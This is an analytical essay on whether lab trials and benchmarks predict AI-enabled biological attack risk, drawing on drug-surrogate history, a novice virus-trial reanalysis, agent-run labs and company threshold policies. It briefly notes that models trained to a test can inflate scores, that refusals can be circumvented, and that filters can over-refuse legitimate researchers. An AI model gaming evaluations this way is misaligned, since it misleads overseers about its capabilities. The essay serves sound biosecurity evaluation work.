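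A trial of the new model measures how many people reach each surrogate result, but researchers have to use older evidence or judgement to estimate how often those people would go on to cause harm. The prediction works only if that estimate still applies. A relation is transportable if it holds for treatments, people or settings other than those in which researchers measured it. Meeting Prentice's independence condition doesn't establish transportability, because the condition compares the two arms of a single trial. A surrogate could therefore meet it with 2025 models and still mislead with 2026 models.

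Developers face the same problem one step earlier, when they use a model's test scores to predict how much it would help a novice in a laboratory. Researchers can check that prediction with another laboratory trial, but they cannot check whether laboratory results predict what would happen in an attack.

### The same surrogate in different drug classes

Drug regulators do not assume that a surrogate accepted for one class of drugs will work for another. The FDA publishes a table of surrogate endpoints that companies may use, listing the disease, patients and drug mechanism for each. It marks some surrogates as suitable for any mechanism, but still decides case by case whether to accept one for a new drug.

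Diabetes drugs show that two treatments can have similar effects on a surrogate but different effects on the outcomes it is meant to predict. After the dispute over rosiglitazone, the FDA told companies in 2008 to check that new diabetes drugs did not cause a large increase in heart disease, even if they lowered blood sugar. Saxagliptin and empagliflozin, which work in different ways, both lowered glycated haemoglobin, a measure of blood sugar, by a fraction of a percentage point more than a placebo. In a trial of 16,492 patients, saxagliptin did not reduce cardiovascular events, and 3.5% of patients taking it were admitted to hospital for heart failure, compared with 2.8% on placebo. In a trial of 7,020 patients, 3.7% of those taking empagliflozin died of cardiovascular causes, compared with 5.9% on placebo.

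A surrogate checked on one drug does sometimes hold for another. Statins lower LDL cholesterol and prevent heart attacks. Ezetimibe lowers LDL by a different mechanism, and the FDA approved it in 2002 on that basis. Thirteen years later, a trial of 18,144 patients found that adding it to a statin reduced cardiovascular events over seven years from 34.7% to 32.7%, about what the statin trials would lead one to expect from that reduction in LDL. Torcetrapib also lowered LDL, but more of the patients taking it died. It was not possible to tell from the cholesterol results alone which of these two drugs would reduce cardiovascular events as statins do.

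A new chatbot that gives more accurate answers is perhaps like a higher dose of the same drug, but an AI agent that controls laboratory equipment is more like a new class of drug, because it helps through a different mechanism.

### A second look at the virus trial

The AI arm did worse than the internet arm on the virus trial's DNA assembly task. Participants had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17, choose a method for joining them, and then join them by hand. The models should have been able to help with both choices, because these needed only a computer.

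In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis of the AI arm's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They work at RAND and at SecureBio, the nonprofit that developed the Virology Capabilities Test. In the original coding, 56 of the 60 people who requested any materials had requested the correct ones, but only 12 went on to make the correct DNA. This suggested that most failed because they lacked practical skill.

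But according to the notebooks, many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore recoded each person by the pieces they used in their last attempt.

| Stage of the DNA task | People in the AI arm | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the AI arm | 77 | |
| Requested any materials | 60 | 78% |
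| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 | 55% |
| Also used a workable method | 29 | 88% |
| Made both DNA products correctly | 12 | 41% |

Under the original coding, 12 of the 56 people who made a correct choice succeeded in the lab (21%), compared with 12 of 29 (41%) under the new coding. Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had no workable combination of pieces and method in their last attempt, and the other 17 had one.

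The mistakes often came from the models. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, a senior author of the original trial, as saying the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Much of the difficulty in this task therefore came from poor advice about a problem that a better model could solve on a computer.

Practical skill was still a barrier, since more than half of the people with a workable plan failed. Rodriguez and colleagues also caution that people who chose badly might have failed at the bench anyway, so 41% is the highest the success rate "could be" rather than a firm estimate. Suppose all 60 had received correct advice and followed it. If none of the 31 who chose badly could do the bench work, the AI arm's success rate would have stayed at 15.6%. If they were as good at it as the 29 with a workable plan,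 about 25 people would have succeeded, or 32%. The internet arm's rate was 18.4%, so the risk ratio for this task could have been anywhere from 0.85 to about 1.75.

Coding only the last attempt may also exaggerate the problem with the advice. Someone could have used the right pieces, failed through clumsiness, concluded that the pieces were wrong and switched to others. The new coding would record that person as having chosen the wrong pieces. Because the recoded figures cover only the AI arm, they also can't be used to tell whether AI users chose badly more often than people who had to work out the choice from websites.

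Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models avoid several of the consequential mistakes that mid-2025 models made and handle badly written prompts much better. They infer that a new trial could find greater uplift, which is plausible, especially for DNA assembly. AI agents can also design functional DNA sequences for laboratory synthesis, according to *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary on a RAND evaluation by Brady, Lee and colleagues.

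Even if a model answers a question correctly in a test, a participant still has to ask the question, recognise that the answer is better than a plausible one from a website, and carry it out correctly in the experiment. The next mistake might also come at a step that participants reached too rarely in 2025 for it to appear in the transcripts. Only a new trial with a control group could show how much the better advice helps.

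SecureBio's scientists also argue that the remaining manual barrier is lower than people assume. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock, Mak and several colleagues sort laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it. They put learning to recognise common failures at weeks to months, and learning to diagnose undocumented problems at years. As evidence that the basic skills are common, they cite the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter a biological engineering competition each year.

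Those students mostly had teachers and working laboratories, so the numbers are weak evidence about people learning alone. The virus trial is a better test, and its results are mixed. More than half of the internet arm learned to grow cells within eight weeks, but only 11.8% produced the virus. If Jia and colleagues are right, a better model could help most with problems that take experts years to learn to diagnose, because a novice can learn the manual techniques without it. A laboratory trial of mainly basic manual tasks would then miss much of the new model's effect.

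### How a new model can break the relation

Once a model removes one obstacle, another starts to limit the result. In the AI arm of the virus trial, 14 of 77 people produced the virus and 4 of them completed all three core tasks. If better advice about DNA had allowed all 14 to finish, the completion rate would have risen from 5.2% to 18.2%. It could have risen further only if AI had also helped more people produce the virus. A test of DNA design might therefore predict completion well while design errors are common, but hardly at all once they are rare.

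The new obstacle could be deciding what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) is a benchmark by the company Gamow Labs, unrelated to the older LAB-Bench. It gave AI agents 20 sets of real laboratory records from drug discovery and genomics. Each agent had to choose the next experiment, and graders used 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria to compare its choice with what the laboratory had decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one.

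Each task was run only once, so the 95% interval for each of the two leaders is about 15 points wide, and a sensible experiment could lose marks for differing from the laboratory's choice. Even so, the results suggest that a model can be excellent at answering questions about an experiment but mediocre at running a project. Reilly and colleagues also found that the agent often showed, after a one-sentence hint, that it had the knowledge it needed. A user who knows enough to give such a hint will get much more from the same model than one who does not.

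Question sets also reach a ceiling. According to the UK AI Security Institute, models now outperform experts with doctorates on open-ended questions, protocol writing and laboratory troubleshooting. Hindustan Times reports that the latest models score between 55% and 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, comparable with teams of the best human virologists. Those scores can still rise, but as they approach the maximum, the same improvement in ability raises them less. Tripling the odds of a correct answer raises a score of 50% to 75%, but a score of 95% to only 98%. A developer who had learned from earlier models what gain in the laboratory goes with each extra point on the test would then underestimate the new model.

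If a developer trains a model on questions like those in the test, the model's score may rise even if its advice to a struggling beginner doesn't improve. Reilly and colleagues try to prevent this by keeping their tasks private and using records that are unlikely to be on the internet. Training a model to refuse dangerous questions can lower its score, though someone who gets around the refusals would still have access to all the information the model can provide.

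A model can also become more useful without changing, because its users improve. In the virus trial, participants' use of AI ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Hong and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that previous experience with AI changed how AI affected cell culture (p = 0.12), but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect. They warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, or of what people could do with tools built on the models.

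Newer models may instead take less skill to use. If 2026 models handle vague or badly written prompts better, as Rodriguez and colleagues report, beginners will benefit most. Test scores will hardly reflect this improvement, because experts write the test questions and state the problem clearly.

### Agents and automated laboratories

The relation between test scores and laboratory success changes most if the user no longer does the laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) tested whether GPT-5 could improve a standard method of copying DNA, in a harmless system set up with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio. GPT-5 proposed changes, scientists carried them out and uploaded the results, and the model used them to plan the next round. The final version produced 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of starting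 DNA.

The scientists did the skilled lab work but contributed no ideas. OpenAI then tested a robot that translates written instructions into movements, using the standard method and one of GPT-5's early improvements. The robot ranked the two methods correctly, and the relative gain was similar: the improvement raised the yield 2.13-fold when the robot did the work and 2.39-fold when people did it. But the robot obtained only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies, so an investigator who assumed its yields would match people's would have overestimated them about tenfold.

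*A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes a much larger project, in which GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 experiments over six rounds for the mostly automated laboratory of Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company. The project aimed to make a fluorescent protein cheaply, and it reduced the cost to $422 a gram from the previous record of $698. People chose the problem and set the limits within which the model worked. The biggest improvement came when GPT-5 gained access to the internet and data analysis tools, but staff improved two of the ingredients at the same time, so Buntz cautions against giving the model all the credit.

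Neither project shows that a novice could use such a laboratory to do harm. Both had expert staff, and a company that runs an automated laboratory can refuse an order. But if novices could have such a laboratory do the work, their own skill at pipetting and growing cells would no longer limit them. The useful surrogates would then be whether they could get access, pay for the work and avoid the laboratory's checks. The virus trial measured none of these. MATS's *Active Site*, a page about research placements at the nonprofit that ran the trial, lists AI-directed laboratory automation and uplift for experts among the areas the nonprofit is considering for future evaluations.

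### Calibrating on one generation and predicting the next

An invented example shows how far off a prediction can be. Suppose a task has a design stage and a bench stage, as DNA assembly does, and a written test measures only design. Investigators run a laboratory trial with three models from one generation. For each model, the share of users who produce a workable design equals the share of test questions the model answers correctly, and 40% of people with a workable design succeed at the bench.

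| Model | Test score | Success in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 12% |
| B | 40% | 16% |
| C | 50% | 20% |

The three results lie exactly on a line, so the trial-level R² is 1:

laboratory success = 0.4 × test score

A model from the next generation scores 90%, and the line predicts that 36% of its users will succeed. The table gives the true success rate under several assumptions about what has changed.

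| What happens with the new model | Workable designs | Success at the bench | True laboratory success | Error in the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 90% | 40% | 36% | None |
| Its developer trained it for the test | 60% | 40% | 24% | 12 points too high |
| The extra people with workable designs are clumsier | 90% | 31% | 28% | 8 points too high |
| It also diagnoses bench problems from photographs | 90% | 70% | 63% | 27 points too low |
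| An automated laboratory does the bench work | 90% | 95% | 86% | 50 points too low |

When nothing else changes, laboratory success nearly doubles from model C's 20%, and the test predicts it exactly, so greater uplift alone does not make the surrogate fail. In the other rows, the relation between the test and laboratory success has changed, and the perfect fit across the first three models did not predict the change. In the row with clumsier people, the half of all users who would have had a workable design even with model C still succeed 40% of the time, but the further 40% of users who have one only with the new model succeed just 20% of the time.

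The errors matter most near a threshold. If a company had decided to add safeguards once half of novices could complete the task, then in every row it would release the new model without safeguards, although the true rate exceeds half in the last two rows.

A small new laboratory trial would be enough to detect large errors. If the predicted rate is 36% and the true rate is 63%, about 25 people with AI give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the true rate is 28%, the trial would need about 270. Recalibration is therefore a practical way to catch a test that has become badly misleading, but keeping a test accurate requires much larger trials.

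### Trials twice a year

Righetti proposes something like this in his post for METR. Developers would keep testing every new model with written benchmarks, and separate randomised trials, perhaps two a year at first, would check whether the benchmarks still predict what people can do. He argues that a trial for every release is infeasible because companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four new frontier models appeared while the virus trial was running.

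Righetti gives those four launches as a reason for separating the trials from the release schedule, but they are also a problem for his proposal. Participants in the virus trial had GPT-5 for only the last 12 of 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last five, so the result reflects a mix of models weighted towards the older ones. The last session was on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026, six months later. If an eight-week trial began every six months and each was reported six months after it ended, each result would arrive only as the next trial was ending.

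The delay is tolerable only if a company can still act on the result. Righetti restricts his proposal to releases that are at least partly reversible, where a company can tighten a model's safeguards after a trial finds more uplift than expected. The proposal does not work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot withdraw the copies. He also excludes cases where the danger between trials would be too great.

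Righetti regards cost as a smaller obstacle than staff. The virus trial cost $1.9 million, which is between the estimated costs of two well-known biology benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test ($0.4 million) and LAB-Bench ($2.9 million). Benchmarks also lose much of their value when models overtake experts, often within months. But the trial took four people more than a year of full-time work. Once investigators have recruited participants, adding another model costs little, and he suggests that they could recruit continuously and give each new group the latest models.

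Adding models to each trial would also provide more data for estimating the trial-level R². Each comparison of a model with the control group gives one pair of effects, one on the test and one in the laboratory, and the estimate requires many pairs. With one pair per trial and two trials a year, investigators would have ten pairs after five years, and the oldest would come from models that nobody used anymore. If the correlation between the effects in those ten pairs were 0.7, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.13 to 0.92, so the test could explain anywhere from almost none to most of the variation in laboratory uplift.

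Regular trials are still worth running, because the alternative is to rely on a relation measured once, in the summer of 2025. But they would update only estimates of how well tests predict laboratory work, not of how well laboratory work predicts an attack.

### What forecasters expect from a repeat

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes its result as a snapshot of mid-2025 and says the investigators are committed to repeating the trial. No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published by early November 2026.

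The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expect slow progress. After learning that 5.2% of the AI arm had completed the core tasks, they gave a median forecast of 7% for a repeat in 2026 (the middle half of answers ran from 6% to 7.5%) and 11% for one in 2030 (8% to 15%). The 2026 range looks too narrow for a group whose median forecast for the original trial was 27%, and they may have overcorrected for that error.

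They also gave these forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues published the reanalysis, which gives a reason to expect a larger rise. In the optimistic calculation from the recoded data, correct advice would have roughly doubled success at DNA assembly. If the people who produced the virus had benefited in the same proportion, about 8 of the 77 would have completed all three core tasks. That is close to the median forecast of 11% for 2030, even with no improvement in how well AI helps people grow cells or produce a virus. The true gain could be much smaller, because the people able to produce the virus may already have chosen their DNA correctly.

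A repeat trial of the same size would be too small to show whether the forecasters were right about 2026. In an arm of 77 people, 7% would be five or six completions, compared with four in 2025. Detecting a rise from 5.2% to 7% between two trials would take about 2,800 people in each AI arm, and a rise to 11% would take about 340.

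## What a result on a surrogate lets one claim about risk

A drug company has to show that its drug works before a regulator approves it. If the surrogate is poor, a useless or harmful drug may improve it and reach patients, as happened with encainide and flecainide. In a trial of AI uplift, finding no effect favours release. If the surrogate misses the way a model helps attackers, the investigators find no effect and the company releases a dangerous model.

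This reversal also changes who gains from a weak trial. Small samples, bored participants and inconsistent scoring all make a real effect harder to detect. A drug company has a reason to avoid these flaws, because they will probably keep its drug from being approved. An AI company whose trial has the same flaws will probably get the null result it was hoping for, even if nobody there intends to mislead.

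### From a null result to low risk

The argument that a model is safe because a trial found no uplift has five premises:

1. The harm requires the step that the trial measured.
2. AI did not raise success at that step by an amount that matters.
3. Real attackers are no more able than the participants.
4. The participants got all the help the model can give.
5. Attackers have no other route that avoids the step.

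If one of these five premises is false, the risk may still be low, but the trial does not show that it is. Someone who is 90% confident in each premise, and treats them as independent, should be 59% confident that all five are true.

Investigators can often show easily that the harm requires the measured step. For example, nobody can release a virus without first obtaining one. But AI could increase attacks without affecting the trial's result if it helped only with later steps. To rule this out, investigators need causal necessity, which means that AI changes the harm only where it changes the surrogate. They can make causal necessity more plausible by measuring the last step they safely can and testing separately whether AI helps with the steps they left out.

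Attackers may also avoid the measured step by paying someone else to do it, stealing the finished product or choosing a different weapon. Trials often don't give participants these options. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026) describes a study in which Amazon tested a model before release by having non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The investigators assigned each participant a weapon and a target, which made the plans easier to compare but meant the study could not show whether AI would lead attackers to an easier route.

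Nobody can prove that participants got all the help a model can give, because someone may always find a better prompt or build a better tool. But investigators can at least compare participants with expert users of the model. If the expert users do much better, the trial has underestimated what the model could contribute. This comparison would have been useful in the virus trial, where participants may not have used the models well. Even if participants use the models well, the result applies only to the models in the trial.

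### Novices or experts

Most of the biology trials study beginners, and critics argue that this is the wrong group. Experts know what to ask a model and can recognise a wrong answer, so they will probably benefit from a better model before beginners do. A company that waits for beginners to succeed would then find out about the danger late. Past attackers have also had training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science, and the FBI concluded that a US government biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

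The case for studying novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose one American in a million would carry out a mass attack if they could. That makes 300 people in a population of 300 million, but an expected 0.2 among 200,000 biologists with doctorates. If AI raised the biologists' chance of success by 50 percentage points, it would add an expected 0.1 successful attackers. Raising the chance of success among the 300 by one in 3,000 would add the same number.

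This argument shows that novices matter, but it also makes a null result from a trial of novices less reassuring. No feasible trial could detect a rise of one in 3,000, so such a result would not rule out the increase that makes novices worth studying. The argument also assumes that experts are no more likely than anyone else to attempt an attack. Righetti assumes they are more likely to, which is partly why biologists with doctorates account for most of the baseline risk in his model.

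Results from one group may not hold for the other, so investigators should choose the group that matches the claim they want to make. Gupta and colleagues set a minimum and a maximum level of knowledge for each type of weapon. For biology, participants needed to have completed at least one relevant college course but could not have finished a degree in the subject. The study therefore provides no direct evidence about biology graduates, who may know enough to use a model's advice well but not enough to manage without it.

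Experts are harder to study because they differ so much from one another. A crossover trial, in which each expert does one task with AI and a similar one without, would reduce this problem by comparing each person with themselves. Tasks that challenge an expert may also be closer to dangerous research, and therefore harder to justify.

Attackers may also be more motivated than participants, whatever their training. Paying participants for success instead of by the hour would narrow this gap but not close it.

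### An upper limit, set in advance

A p-value cannot show whether AI raised success by an amount that matters. A p-value above 0.05 means only that the data are reasonably compatible with no effect. They may be just as compatible with a large one. The confidence interval shows the range of effects that fit the data, and for a claim of safety the important part is its upper end. Suppose that a company has decided that a doubling of the success rate would be too much, and that four trials give these results:

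| Invented trial | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Statistically significant? | Rules out a doubling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 (0.4 to 2.5) | No | No |
| B | 1.1 (0.8 to 1.5) | No | Yes |
| C | 1.3 (1.1 to 1.5) | Yes | Yes |
| D | 2.5 (1.3 to 4.8) | Yes | No |

A company that looked only at p-values would release the model from trial A and hold back the model from trial C. By its own standard it should do the opposite, because of the two trials, only trial C rules out a doubling.

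The company has to choose its limit before the trial, because anyone who has seen the result could pick a limit that gives the conclusion they want. For example, the upper end of the virus trial's interval was 2.62, which rules out a tripling but not a doubling.

Drug regulators have used limits of this kind to check for side effects. In its 2008 guidance on diabetes drugs, the FDA wanted the upper end of the 95% interval for the cardiovascular risk ratio to be below 1.8 before approval. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. A small trial with a wide interval could not meet these limits, so companies had a reason to run large ones.

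The size of an uplift trial depends heavily on how large an increase it needs to rule out. Suppose that AI has no effect and that 6.6% of the control group succeed, as in the virus trial. A trial then needs about 460 people per arm for an 80% chance that its interval will exclude a doubling of the success rate, but only about 86 per arm for the same chance of excluding a fivefold increase.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends setting a threshold for practical importance before the analysis, and considering an equivalence test when investigators expect little or no effect. An equivalence test checks whether the whole plausible range of effects lies within limits set beforehand. The paper also recommends a significance threshold of 0.005, which is less suitable for safety decisions because a trial of the same size will miss real uplift more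 often. A trial with 80% power at the usual 0.05 level has only about 50% power at 0.005, and needs about 70% more people to get back to 80%.

Ideally, the limit would come from the target outcome. A company would decide how much extra risk is acceptable, then work back to the surrogate, much as medical researchers do with the surrogate threshold effect. If risk rises with a constant elasticity, the calculation is:

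limit for the surrogate = (acceptable risk ratio)^(1 ÷ elasticity)

If a company would accept a 50% rise in the risk of an outbreak, the limit on the risk ratio for laboratory success is 2.25 with an elasticity of 0.5, which is roughly what the forecasters' answers imply, and 1.5 with an elasticity of 1. Because the elasticity is only a matter of opinion, a cautious company would use the lower limit. Even a rough calculation is useful, because the company has to state how much extra risk it will accept.

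### When a gain raises the risk

A gain at one step raises the risk only if that step was a bottleneck, meaning that it stopped people who could have managed everything else. Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out an attack, and only 10 of them could do the laboratory work. AI raises the number of the 1,000 who can write a good plan from 200 to 600.

| Who could already write a good plan | Able to attack without AI | Able to attack with AI |
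|---|---|---|
| All 10 people with laboratory skill | 10 | 10 |
| The same share of skilled and unskilled people | 2 | 6 |
| None of the 10, though all of them can with AI | 0 | 10 |

The trial reports that AI tripled the number of good plans in every row, but the number of capable attackers may stay the same or rise from zero to ten. To find out which row applies, investigators need to test planning and laboratory skill in the same people.

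In Amazon's study, Gupta and colleagues compared people who used the model from the start of planning to people who had only a search engine. Experts scored each plan's accuracy, completeness and chance of success without knowing which group it came from. The investigators counted uplift as "material" only if it was statistically significant and large enough to matter, and they confirmed it only for radiological weapons. This result supports the claim that the model improved radiological plans, but it supports a claim about radiological attacks only if poor planning was stopping people who could have obtained the materials and avoided the police.

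Another group planned without the model on the first day and used it to revise their plans on the second. This comparison is weaker because nobody revised a plan without the model, so the plans might have improved anyway with another day's work.

The criteria also make uplift quite hard to confirm. They require uplift across the key steps of an attack, so a model that removed a single obstacle might not meet them, even if that obstacle was the bottleneck. The gain must also be significant, so an imprecise estimate fails just as a small one does. The absence of confirmed uplift for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons is therefore not evidence that the model gave none.

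Poor prompting and low motivation usually hide a gain, so they can explain a null result but are unlikely to explain a positive one. Graders' bias towards fluent writing, however, can create the appearance of a gain.

### How companies use these results

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic harm. It crosses the second if it could significantly help more capable groups, such as expert teams with moderate resources, develop weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes like COVID-19. Trials with novices are relevant to the first threshold but provide almost no evidence about the second.

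Anthropic applies stricter safeguards without waiting for proof that a model has crossed a threshold, as it did with Claude Opus 4. Similarly, in July 2025 OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer, as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. A model at that level could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this, and described the classification as a precaution.

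Amazon's criteria instead put the burden of proof on showing that uplift exists. Suppose a trial finds a risk ratio of 2, with an interval from 0.8 to 5. Under criteria like Amazon's, the uplift is unconfirmed because the result isn't statistically significant. Under Anthropic and OpenAI's approach, the company adds safeguards because a fivefold increase remains possible. In practice the difference may be smaller than this example suggests, since Gupta and colleagues distinguish early warning signs from confirmed uplift and report that their findings informed decisions about safeguards and release.

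Precaution makes sense when one kind of error does far more harm than the other. In Righetti's scenario, AI raises expected deaths from engineered epidemics by 12,000 a year. If there is a 5% chance that a new model would have this effect, and safeguards would prevent half of the increase, adding them would save 300 lives a year on average. These figures are very uncertain, but the safeguards would have to do considerable damage to outweigh that benefit. The case for precaution is even stronger when anyone can download the model's weights, because the release can't be undone.

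One argument against precaution is that a filter that blocks dangerous biology will also refuse some legitimate researchers, which slows work on vaccines and treatments and leads to deaths that are hard to count. Precaution can also make trials pointless. Almost no small trial can rule out a large effect, so a company that restricts every model it cannot show to be safe will restrict nearly all of them, whatever its trials find. The company then has little reason to pay for a better trial, and outsiders cannot tell from the classification how dangerous a model is.

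The company could answer much of this second objection by setting an upper limit on acceptable uplift in advance. It would restrict a new model by default, but could relax the restrictions if a large enough trial ruled out uplift above that limit. The trial would still have to satisfy the other premises, so a precise result from novices with poor prompting skills should not be enough.

### What investigators should report

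Medical researchers have checklists for trials that rely on surrogates. SPIRIT is a standard list of what a trial's protocol should include, and CONSORT is a similar list for the published report. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) sets out nine items for the protocols of trials whose primary outcome is a surrogate. The companion paper, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (2024), sets out eleven for the published reports. Nearly 200 investigators, clinicians, regulators, patients and others rated the proposed items.

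Such checklists are necessary because investigators often leave out the most important information, which is whether the surrogate is valid. Manyara and colleagues cite an analysis of trials published in 2005 and 2006, in which only 37 of 109 reports with a surrogate as the primary outcome discussed its validity. They also cite a review of cancer trials, in which the treatment effect on the surrogate correlated poorly with the effect on survival for 52% of surrogates and strongly for only 23%.

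Most of the items need little change for AI trials:

| Medical item | What investigators could report in an AI trial |
|---|---|
| Name the surrogate and the target outcome | Three laboratory tasks stand for making a dangerous virus |
| Explain why the trial uses a surrogate | Ethics, law or the rarity of the harm |
| List the other surrogates considered | Why they chose laboratory work over a written protocol, or the reverse |
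| Give the evidence that the surrogate predicts the target, or admit that there is none | Tests of earlier links, forecasts or expert judgement |
| State whether that evidence comes from a similar setting | Which models and users, and whether safeguards were on |
| State whether the sample size reflects an effect large enough to predict a change in the target | The upper limit and the reasons for choosing it |
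| Describe plans to verify the result on the target outcome | Tests against a later step, or authorised attacks in cyber research |

The most important checklist items are naming the target outcome and giving the evidence that links it to the surrogate. If investigators do not name the target, readers can easily take "few novices completed the tasks" to mean "few novices could make a weapon". Under the medical checklists, investigators can satisfy the second item by stating that they have no evidence for the link, so AI researchers could adopt it immediately, even in biology.

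Other items in the medical checklists are harder to apply to AI trials. One item requires investigators to state whether and how they told participants before enrolment that the trial relies on a surrogate. Manyara and colleagues could not find a published trial that had done this well. In a persuasion trial, telling participants this could reveal what the investigators were trying to measure.

AI researchers have begun to write their own standards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists what developers should disclose when they test a model's chemical and biological capabilities. Developers should state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, which findings would prove their conclusions wrong, and whether they registered these conditions in advance. They should also disclose how long they had to interpret the results before release and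 any notable disagreement about them. If details are too sensitive to publish, the paper recommends showing them to an independent body, which would add a statement to the developer's report. The same arrangement would suit evidence about how closely a substitute task resembles a dangerous one.

STREAM is mainly a standard for benchmarks and gives only preliminary guidance on trials with people. Gupta and colleagues note that no developer's report had met STREAM's criteria.

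*Principles and Guidelines* gives 33 guidelines for randomised trials. Investigators should choose one primary outcome, define the study population and disclose any support from a company whose product they test. Before collecting data, they should also explain how they expect AI to affect the outcome, because a null result is otherwise impossible to interpret. Nobody has tested whether following the guidelines improves research. None of them requires investigators to name the target outcome, so investigators could follow all 33 and publish a precise effect on three laboratory tasks without saying which outcome the tasks are surrogates for.

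The guidelines include a model sentence for reporting a result, which gives the population, the effect with its interval, the comparison and the period. Adding the two most important medical items would take one more sentence. For the virus trial, the full statement could be:

*Among novices in the Boston area, eight weeks of access to mid-2025 AI models multiplied the share who completed three laboratory tasks by 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), compared with the internet alone. The tasks stand for making a dangerous virus, and no study has measured how well they predict it.*
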